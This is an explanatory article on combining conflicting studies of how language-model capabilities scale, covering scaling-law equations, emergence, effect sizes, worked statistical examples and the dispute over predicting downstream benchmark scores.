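# Combining conflicting evidence on how AI capabilities scale

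## Scaling laws, emergence and why studies disagree

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers fit one to small, cheap models to estimate how a large, expensive model will perform, which is roughly how *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines the term. Forecasters use the same equations to judge what future models may be able to do. Both groups have to work with published results that conflict, sometimes over the numbers and sometimes over whether there is a trend at all. Medicine and the social sciences have a standard set of tools for handling conflicting studies, known as meta-analysis. Scaling research can use these tools, although they don't fit it well.

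### The quantities and the basic equation

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and large models have many billions of them. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate of compute is C ≈ 6ND, so doubling either one doubles the compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, warns that this estimate may fail for models that take in very long texts at once, because the length of the text then adds further compute.

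Researchers measure performance in two main ways. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token during pretraining, the first and main stage of training, so lower is better. Benchmark accuracy is the share of items a model gets right on a fixed test, such as a set of exam questions. Scores on tasks and benchmarks, called downstream performance, are what most people care about and are harder to predict than the loss.

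A model family is a set of models that one developer builds with the same recipe, differing mainly in size or training compute. Comparing small and large models within a family is close to a controlled experiment, whereas across families the training data and architecture change along with size. Well-controlled families are scarce outside English, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of how well language models predict human reading. For that study, researchers had to train their own family of five Chinese models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. Families also differ in how much they gain from size. On *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, accuracy rose steeply with size in one family of Qwen3 models but levelled off much lower in the older Qwen2.5 family. The two families therefore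 had different scaling slopes, meaning the change in a performance measure for each tenfold increase in scale.

The most widely used equation for the loss comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted pretraining loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and compute because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast the terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Researchers estimate all five constants together by fitting the equation to the final losses of many training runs.

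*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a fit to runs on C4, a large collection of web text, with roughly E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and a = b = 0.353. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 2.56. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 2.18. Another hundredfold increase in compute, divided the same way, lowers it to 2.01. The first increase reduces the loss by about 0.38 and the second by only about 0.17. The predicted loss never falls below 1.87, however much compute is used.

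The equation also determines how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. The best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). If developers follow that rule, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as its starting point. When a and b are about equal, the best size grows roughly as the square root of compute. Parameters and data then grow at about the same rate, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows.

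### Four kinds of conflict

The best-known conflict is over that rule for model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reports that the best size grows with compute as C^0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, but as C^0.50 in the Chinchilla paper. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the higher exponent gives a model about 155 times larger and the lower one a model about 32 times larger. Estimates can differ a good deal even within one paper. For a single compute budget, the Chinchilla paper puts the best size at 40 billion parameters by one method and dataset and, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* points out, at 73 billion by another method on C4. A good fit at small scale also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla equation did worse as the gap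 in compute widened between the runs it was fitted to and the runs it had to predict. This is a problem for forecasters, who have to predict across wide gaps.

Other studies disagree about the shape of the curve. The loss falls smoothly with scale, but performance on some tasks stays near chance up to some scale and then rises sharply, a pattern called emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses three-digit addition as a standard example. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the usual definition, from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring can produce the jump, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this objection alongside the original claim. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument over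 metrics misses the point, because large nonlinear systems produce new abilities that nobody can derive from their parts. That may be right about neural networks, but it doesn't give forecasters a curve to use. Jumps also make studies harder to combine. If performance on a task jumps at some model size, a study of models below that size will report a slope near zero and a study that spans the jump will report a steep one, and both can be accurate.

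Some scores get worse with scale, which is called inverse scaling. Others follow a U-shaped curve, falling first and recovering later. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 92 open models and fitted a simple scaling law to each of their benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, appeared to follow a U-shaped curve. Psycholinguists predict how people read from a model's surprisal, which measures how improbable the model finds each word. They have found inverse scaling in English, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* set out to test for it in Chinese. A larger model that matches human readers less well has not necessarily lost any ability, so it matters what a study counts as good performance. Pooling results that move in opposite directions can also mislead, because the average of a rising slope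 and a falling slope can be close to zero and describe neither task.

Finally, researchers disagree about whether small models can be used to predict the downstream performance of larger ones. Several teams report that task scores follow a simple function of the pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks from one of those reports and judged only 39% of them smooth and predictable. Scores on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rise and fall irregularly in one team's results but follow a clean trend in another's, although both teams trained models on the C4 dataset. The teams differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. So a task that is predictable in one setup may not be predictable in general.

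### What meta-analysis was built for

Meta-analysis uses statistics to combine the results of separate studies into an overall estimate. It is well suited to a set of studies such as twenty trials of the same drug on different patients, where each trial reports one effect and a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result). The analyst converts every result to a common measure, the effect size, and takes a weighted average. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that if two studies report the same effect and one has a much smaller variance, that one counts for more. Researchers in most fields expect the true effect to differ between studies, so a random-effects model gives each study its own true effect, drawn from a shared distribution. The model also estimates the between-study variance, or tau squared, which is how much the true effects vary once sampling error is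 removed. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (2024) describes how, if the true effects vary a lot, meta-regression can relate the differences to moderators, which are features of the studies such as the dose or the length of the trial. The analyst should also check for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

Scaling research differs from this picture in almost every respect. Few laboratories can afford large training runs, so a long list of results may rest on a handful of independent efforts. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, describe the extreme case: many of the 4,000 or more models on a public leaderboard are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, and treating them as independent evidence (pseudo-replication) makes estimates look more precise than they are. The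 laboratories also share benchmarks, so a flaw in one popular test biases many results in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the bias. A drug trial produces one effect, but a scaling study produces a curve with several constants, and two studies may not even fit the same equation. Standard errors are often missing, with exceptions such as *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), which gives them for every exponent it fits. Published intervals can also be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate one of the Chinchilla fits and calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. Since weight normally grows in proportion to the number of observations,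 a meta-analysis that used those intervals could give the study over a thousand times too much weight.

### How far synthesis has gone

Most attempts to bring the scaling literature together are narrative reviews. The *Scaling laws literature review* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes that test loss scales predictably across a wide range of architectures and tasks, but that breaks in a trend are hard to foresee from smaller-scale data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) concludes that the laws do not always carry over between architectures and training strategies. Such reviews are useful for finding studies, but they do not estimate the typical slope or how far a new model family might depart from it.

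A few papers use the word meta-analysis for something different from the procedure above. Lourie, Hu and Cho sort tasks into categories and count them, without weighting any result by its precision. Liu and colleagues "meta-analyze" their 92 models by training a regression on the models' features and scores. Adding facts about architecture and training data to size and token count improved the regression's predictions by 3% to 28%, in relative terms.

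The random-effects idea is used more in studies that evaluate many models on the same tests. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark study, gives each model family its own starting level and its own slope on parameter count. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also lets families differ, and links their benchmark scores to a smaller number of underlying abilities. Hardy and colleagues let the effect of size vary with the benchmark, the contributor and other features of a leaderboard entry, and found so much variation that they consider an average slope on raw scores misleading. These analyses resemble a random-effects meta-analysis, but their data are model scores rather than published findings, so they cannot show whether the published literature is skewed in one direction.

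The closest thing to a conventional synthesis of scaling exponents covers older kinds of machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students each run one protocol on three of 18 datasets, using methods such as random forests and linear regression. This produced 1,648 fitted curves of error against the number of training examples, and Ding pooled their exponents with the DerSimonian–Laird method, a standard random-effects estimator. Although everyone followed the same instructions with the same random seed, the exponents varied by about 14% on average because the students handled details such as missing values differently. A standard error from a single team's curve would not include that variation, which should worry anyone who relies on published exponents. Ding also tested how well a shared exponent transfers to new datasets,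 but did not check for publication bias, and none of the models is a language model.

A slope fitted across AI model families may also overstate the effect of size, as a study of cities illustrates. In *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, Kirkley (2026) studied how income grows with population in 381 US metropolitan areas. Comparing cities with each other gave an exponent of 1.071, which suggests that larger cities are disproportionately rich. Following the same cities over 51 years gave 1.013, which is consistent with income growing in proportion to population. Kirkley attributes the difference to productive people and activities sorting into large cities. Something similar may happen with AI models if the developers who can afford the largest ones also have better data and methods.

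AI researchers have used formal meta-analysis on questions other than scale. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pools 20 studies of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), puts average accuracy at 0.80, and attributes about 71% of the variation to differences between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes two tests for missing studies, which gave conflicting results. One found signs that less precise studies report different results (a small-study effect), and the other found no missing studies to fill in. Literature searches turn up no study that applies random-effects pooling, heterogeneity statistics and publication-bias tests together to the scaling slopes of language models, though one may exist. The data for such a study would be hard to get. Of the 51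 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe how they fitted their curves, and only 17 provide the scores or model checkpoints needed to refit them.

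## Turning scaling studies into comparable numbers

A meta-analysis starts with a question narrow enough to have one kind of answer, such as how much accuracy on a particular science test rises when a developer keeps the training recipe fixed and uses ten times the compute. This question specifies the outcome, the measure of scale and the comparison, and it largely determines which effect size to use. "Do AI capabilities scale predictably?" is too broad, because results on pretraining loss and results on exam scores could both support a yes, but a reviewer couldn't average them.

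### Four possible effect sizes

Scaling papers offer four main candidates, and they suit different conflicts.

| Effect size | Conflicts it can address | Conflicts it cannot address |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of a loss curve | How fast pretraining loss falls; how to divide compute between parameters and data | Anything about particular tasks |
| Slope in logit accuracy per tenfold compute | How fast scores on a benchmark rise in different model families | Jumps and U-shaped curves, which a single slope averages away |
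| Scale at which performance leaves chance | Where an ability appears | How fast it improves afterwards |
| Error of an extrapolation | Whether small models predict large ones | Which way the trend goes, and how steeply |

The loss exponent is the obvious number to compare because most scaling papers publish one, but it is always estimated together with other constants. In the Chinchilla equation, a fit with a higher irreducible loss E and steeper exponents can match the data almost as well as a fit with a lower E and shallower exponents. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the equation in the standard way to four sets of training runs from earlier papers, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute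 they implied for the same loss. Part of this difference arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best solution, but better fitting doesn't eliminate it. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75 in implied compute. A reviewer who averages exponents and ignores E is therefore using only part of each joint estimate.

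The exponent for the best model size has a related weakness. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists published values from 0.36 for a multimodal model to 0.78 for a protein model, and its table has no standard errors. The paper also simulates a common method of training models of several sizes at each of several fixed budgets and looking for the size with the lowest loss at each budget. On noise-free data with well-centred sizes, the method recovered the exponent exactly but misestimated the best size by a constant factor. Two studies can therefore report the same exponent but different best sizes.

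For downstream performance, a slope in raw percentage points works badly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, has no such limit. If accuracy follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of compute, its logit follows a straight line, and one slope describes the whole curve. Two papers give some support for that shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that benchmark scores generally look roughly S-shaped against compute, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve for pass rates, with an estimated ceiling. But logit slopes are comparable only within a benchmark. The model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each benchmark its own slope, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability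 changes the score a lot.

The scale at which performance rises above chance is a useful measure for arguments about emergence, but it depends heavily on the test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the models averaged 25.9% when they had to choose a letter and 37.5% when they had to complete the question with the text of an answer. The same models were therefore above chance in one format but barely above it in the other. The result also depends on the number of questions. On a four-option test with 500 questions, a model has to score about 28.2% before a one-sided 5% significance test rules out guessing. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, 25.6% is enough, so the 25.9% that Madaan and colleagues describe as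 around chance would just pass. If no model in a study scores above chance, the study gives only a lower bound on the scale needed, which can't be included in an ordinary average.

Extrapolation error can be calculated whichever equation a study fits. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between the predicted and measured scores divided by the measured score. A reviewer who pools such errors has to match studies on how far they extrapolated and choose between relative and absolute error, which can rank tasks differently. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. The predictions missed by 5.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by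 1.5 points on LBPP, a programming test. The relative error was larger on LBPP (13% against 10%) because scores on it were low. Relative and absolute error both discard the sign. The logarithm of predicted over measured performance would keep it, and would reveal a method that always predicts too high.

A very small prediction error may mean little, because a large model's score fluctuates between the last checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of its training. Heineman and colleagues argue that an error smaller than this fluctuation is luck. A close fit to smaller runs also doesn't replace testing how well a curve extrapolates. In one comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, a flexible curve fitted the smaller runs slightly better than a simple power law did, but its average error on the larger runs was 2.7%, compared with 2.0% for the power law.

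### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe and gives the larger one ten times the compute. On a benchmark of 500 questions with four options each, the smaller model gets 40% right and the larger gets 70%. The raw logits of these scores are −0.405 and 0.847, so the raw slope is 1.25 per tenfold increase in compute.

That figure ignores guessing. A model that knows nothing should still score about 25%, so the smaller model is only 15 points above the floor. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

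q = (p − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

The two scores become 0.20 and 0.60, and the slope between their logits is 1.79. The correction adds more than 40% to the slope, so a reviewer who mixed corrected and uncorrected slopes would create a false conflict.

The slope also needs a standard error. With n questions, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The delta method converts this into a standard error for the corrected logit by multiplying it by the logit's rate of change at p. The corrected logit simplifies to ln((p − 0.25)/(1 − p)), so its rate of change is 0.75/((p − 0.25)(1 − p)).

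| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, p | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Raw logit | −0.405 | 0.847 |
| Corrected score, q | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Corrected logit | −1.386 | 0.405 |
| Standard error of p | 0.0219 | 0.0205 |
| Rate of change of the corrected logit | 8.33 | 5.56 |
| Standard error of the corrected logit | 0.183 | 0.114 |

If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the slope is √(0.183² + 0.114²), or about 0.22, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.37 to 2.21. But the scores are not really independent, because both models answered the same questions and a hard question tends to be hard for both. Some of the sampling error therefore cancels in the difference, so 0.22 is probably a little too large. Correcting it would require question-by-question results.

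The slope also depends on the assumed floor and ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues use the same correction but measure the floor by averaging the scores of ten very small models. If that average were 28% in the example instead of 25%, the slope would be 1.95. If wrong answer keys on 5% of the questions lowered the ceiling to 95%, the slope would be 1.89.

The choice of curve matters more for extrapolation. A logistic curve through the two corrected scores predicts an accuracy of 92.5% after another tenfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues prefer a different curve, in which −ln(q) falls as a power of compute. This curve passes through the same two points but predicts about 89%, and its logit slope over the second tenfold increase is only 1.33. If it is right, a study of small models and a study of larger ones from the same family would correctly report different slopes.

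### Variation between training runs

The standard error of 0.22 accounts only for variation in which questions are on the test. Each model's score would also change if the developer trained it again with a new random seed, which sets the initial parameters and often the order of the data, but we can't estimate by how much from one run of each model.

Other experiments give a rough estimate of how much scores vary across seeds. Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 39.7% on ARC-Challenge, a science test with a guessing rate of 25%, which is close to the score of the smaller model in the example. Their final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points across seeds. Adding that much variation at both scales would raise the standard error of the slope only from 0.22 to 0.23.

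Runs vary much more in other settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, reports that the variation between runs is roughly twice the sampling error. If the same ratio held in the example, the standard error would be about 0.48 and the 95% interval would run from 0.85 to 2.73. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the models saw the data in the same order and differed only in their initial parameters.

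Training runs also occasionally go wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent within a size, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and in both the loss had spiked during training. A team that trained only one run per size and used one of those two seeds would have misjudged the top end of its curve.

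Hardly anyone can repeat a very large run to see how much its scores vary, but the variation between late checkpoints may be a usable substitute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order). A reviewer could therefore use checkpoint variation to identify the noisier benchmarks. Using it to fill in a missing standard error is less safe, because the two kinds of variation can be closely correlated and still differ in size.

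### What published papers let a reviewer extract

All this requires accuracies, question counts and training compute, which papers often don't provide. Of the 51 scaling papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 45 quantify a scaling law and 40 describe the training setup, but only 19 come with analysis code. Only 17 provide scores or checkpoints, so a reviewer has to trust the published constants in the other 34. Of the papers that state how many data points they used, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four.

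One workaround is to recover the data from published figures. Besiroglu and colleagues did this for the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot in a plot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs with losses accurate to about 0.01. Czech and colleagues similarly extracted points from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.5368, close to the published 0.537, which suggests the method can work.

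Once the reviewer has the data, they can refit every study by the same procedure, which matters because the fitting procedure affects the answer. When Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data and started the search from the constants Hoffmann's team had published, they got nearly the same constants back. A search from thousands of different starting points found different constants that fit the data better.

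### How one wrong interval can take over an average

The Chinchilla paper estimated the best model size in three ways. The third fits the loss equation to all the runs at once and calculates the exponent for the best size as b/(a + b). Hoffmann's team gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for that exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 of the reconstructed runs and estimated it at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. This gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, about 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published interval would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

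The cause was a setting in the software. The team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team refitted resampled data to measure uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the estimates looked extremely precise. The published constants were also rounded too much. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

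Reviewers usually weight each study by 1/SE², so an interval 50 times too narrow gives a study 2,500 times too much weight. Suppose a reviewer combines the Chinchilla result with twenty other studies, each with an exponent of 0.51 and a standard error of 0.018 (again invented). With the published interval, the Chinchilla result gets 99% of the weight and the pooled exponent is 0.455. With a realistic standard error, it gets the same weight as each of the other studies and the pooled exponent is 0.507. A random-effects model reduces this distortion by adding the between-study variance to each study's own variance, but using one won't reveal that the interval is wrong.

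The practical advice in the Chinchilla paper has held up better than this interval. The corrected fit agrees with the paper's other two methods and with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team used for the Chinchilla model, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports that the main results withstood sizable errors deliberately introduced into the models' parameter counts. So a reviewer could reasonably trust the Chinchilla paper's recommendation without using its published interval as a weight.

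### Counting the same runs twice

The reconstructed Chinchilla data also illustrate pseudo-replication. Hoffmann's team put the exponent for the best model size at 0.454 with their third method, and Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 0.513. Czech and colleagues got 0.567 from 217 data points, or 0.557 when they fitted the logarithm of the loss. Li and colleagues also refitted the reconstruction, as did Mlodozeniec and Frei. A careless reviewer could count these five papers as five separate studies, although Hoffmann's team trained the models only once. The estimates differ because of choices about fitting and filtering, so they can't show how much scaling varies between model families.

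Later papers reuse published constants in the same way. Besiroglu and colleagues list several that relied on the faulty values, including some from their own organisation, Epoch AI. Those papers may be useful for other reasons, but they don't add evidence about the exponent.

Results from a single training run can have the same problem. Because large runs are expensive, many researchers fit curves to checkpoints from the middle of training as well as to finished models. Successive checkpoints share nearly all their training, so their errors tend to be similar. If each pair of n results has a correlation of r, together they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. Twenty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 therefore carry about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. Treating them as twenty independent runs would understate the standard error by a factor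 of more than four.

### Rules to set in advance

Because so many of these choices affect the answer, a reviewer should write them into a protocol before looking at the results. The reporting checklist in the survey by Li and colleagues would work well for recording what each paper did, but the protocol also needs rules for three decisions the reviewer must make.

The first step is to decide which studies to include. A reasonable rule might require at least four model sizes from one family, spanning at least a hundredfold range of compute, on a named version and format of the benchmark. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but they can change the results. When Li and colleagues removed all their models above about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted a great deal. The rule should not require an upward trend, because that would exclude inverse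 scaling by definition.

Each independent training run should contribute one result per outcome. If several papers analyse the same runs, the protocol has to specify which estimate to use, and the reviewer's own refit is usually the best choice. If a study tests the same models on several benchmarks, the reviewer can keep all the scores but has to model the correlation between them. If a run has several checkpoints, the simplest rule is to use the last one, or average the last few to reduce noise, and count the result as one observation.

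Scores near the floor or ceiling need the most care. If the smaller model in the example had scored 27%, the standard error of its corrected logit would have been about 1.0 instead of 0.18. At 24%, the corrected logit would be undefined, because the formula would take the logarithm of a negative number. Krajewski and colleagues deal with this by fitting only runs that score at least five points above chance. This makes the fits more stable, but it keeps lucky runs near the cut-off and drops unlucky ones. It also removes the flat part of an emergent curve.

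A better method is to fit the number of correct answers directly, with a curve that levels off at the guessing rate:

p = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(u + v·log₁₀C))

Here C is compute, v is the corrected logit slope, and u sets the position of the curve. This model can use a score of 24% or 100% without special treatment, and it gives runs near the floor little influence on the slope. It can't estimate a slope from a task on which every model guesses. Van der Wal and colleagues had several such tasks, including ARC-Challenge. The protocol should keep these tasks on record because they are evidence that the threshold lies above the largest model in the study.

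## Counting predictable tasks: the dispute over downstream scaling

When studies don't report comparable numbers, a reviewer can still count how many results support each conclusion. This method, called vote counting, ignores the size and precision of each result. A recent dispute about downstream performance depends partly on such a count, though the findings conflict much less than they seem to. One team reported that a model's average score on a set of tasks follows from its pretraining loss. A second team examined the same tasks one by one and judged that only 18 of the 46 improved predictably. A third then reported fairly accurate predictions on 12 benchmarks.

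### Predicting an average from the loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They first fitted an equation that predicts loss from compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. A second equation converts the loss L into an average error rate over many tasks:

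Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that very poor models approach, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as the loss falls. For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted values were ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. These values give a predicted average error rate of about 60% at a loss of 3.0 and about 49% at a loss of 2.5.

The team fitted the second equation to six small models and used it to predict the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The prediction's relative error was 0.05% on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. The RedPajama result was probably partly luck, since the prediction was off by less than 0.05 percentage points. When the team left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the relative error rose to 10.64%.

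Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for the RedPajama model and by about 80% for the other two. These predictions were also unstable. For models trained on C4, leaving out the same small model cut the prediction error on ARC-Easy, a science test, from 29% to 1%, but raised it on OpenBookQA, another test, from 17% to 96%. Gadre and colleagues acknowledged that single tasks were harder to predict and left them to future work.

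Their average covers 17 of the 46 tasks they ran, the ones on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This selection doesn't seem to explain their success, because the prediction for all 46 tasks missed by less than 3%. But small models do little better than guessing on many of the added tasks, and an average is easier to predict when some of the scores in it barely change.

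### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho took the published results for all 46 tasks, looked at how performance on each changed with the loss, and sorted the tasks into six categories.

| Category | How performance changes as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along a nearly straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction |
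| Noisy | Improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | Improves along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate |

They put 18 tasks (39%) in the predictable category and the other 28 in the remaining five categories. They gave no numerical cut-offs, so another team might well classify some borderline tasks differently. The general picture is not in doubt, though, because Gadre's team had published similar plots. In those plots, ARC-Easy follows a smooth curve, a task about computer science algorithms jumps, and MathQA, a set of maths problems, stays around chance.

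The critics' second argument concerns how loss is measured. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure every model's loss on the same validation corpus, a body of text set aside for testing. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that the choice of corpus can reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the validation corpus was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups did equally well at the same loss when it was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on code.

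C4 probably contains very little code, so models trained on it should have a high loss on code even if they are good at English. Their English scores would then look impressive for their loss when that loss is measured on code. The two plots have the same scores and differ only in the horizontal axis. Gadre and colleagues had warned about this too, and recommended fitting the second equation separately for each training dataset. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues accept that loss tracks capability when the pretraining data stay fixed, and their method relies on this.

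Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared results on 10 of the tasks with those from DataDecide, a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues. They used 200 checkpoints from that project, covering five model sizes and five training datasets, and presented three tasks on which the trends differed. One was Commonsense QA, where Gadre's results were irregular and Magnusson's were clean, as already described. On MMLU, scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide results looked trendless. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute this to the narrow range of losses among those models, so the BoolQ results may not conflict. The two projects also used different testing software, with different prompts, question formats and numbers of worked examples.

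### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

At Apple, Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss and predicted accuracy from training compute. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to each of 12 benchmarks:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. Suppose α is 0.2 and Q starts at 1%. Successive tenfold increases in compute would raise Q to about 5%, 16%, 31%, 48% and 63%. The gains grow at first and eventually shrink.

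The main fits used models with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The team fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations and then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table also shows the prediction errors of their more flexible curve, which allows one change of slope.

| Benchmark | Simple law: average miss (points) | Simple law: relative miss | Flexible curve: average miss (points) |
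|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 2.37% | 5.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.30% | 1.55 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.55% | 0.45 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 1.86% | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 3.74% | 1.73 |
| WinoGrande | 1.19 | 1.64% | 3.63 |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 7.28% | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 6.17% | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 3.45% | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 9.67% | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 5.11% | 2.93 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 13.43% | 0.66 |
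| Average | 2.03 | 4.72% | 2.54 |

An average error of two points is small enough to be useful, and the predictions are for single benchmarks, which Gadre's method predicted poorly. But the team extrapolated by only a factor of 6.7 and did not calculate prediction intervals. There were only about ten larger runs, and they all used the same training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the result as holding "under controlled regimes", which seems about right.

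### Why the results barely conflict

The three teams asked different questions.

| | Gadre and colleagues | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examined | The average over 17 tasks | Each of 46 tasks | Each of 12 benchmarks |
| Predictor | Loss, predicted from compute | Loss | Compute |
| Training data | Three datasets | The same three, plus data from a second project | One mixture, with a repeat on C4 |
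| Results near chance | Dropped weak tasks from the main average | Kept | Dropped weak runs from the fit |
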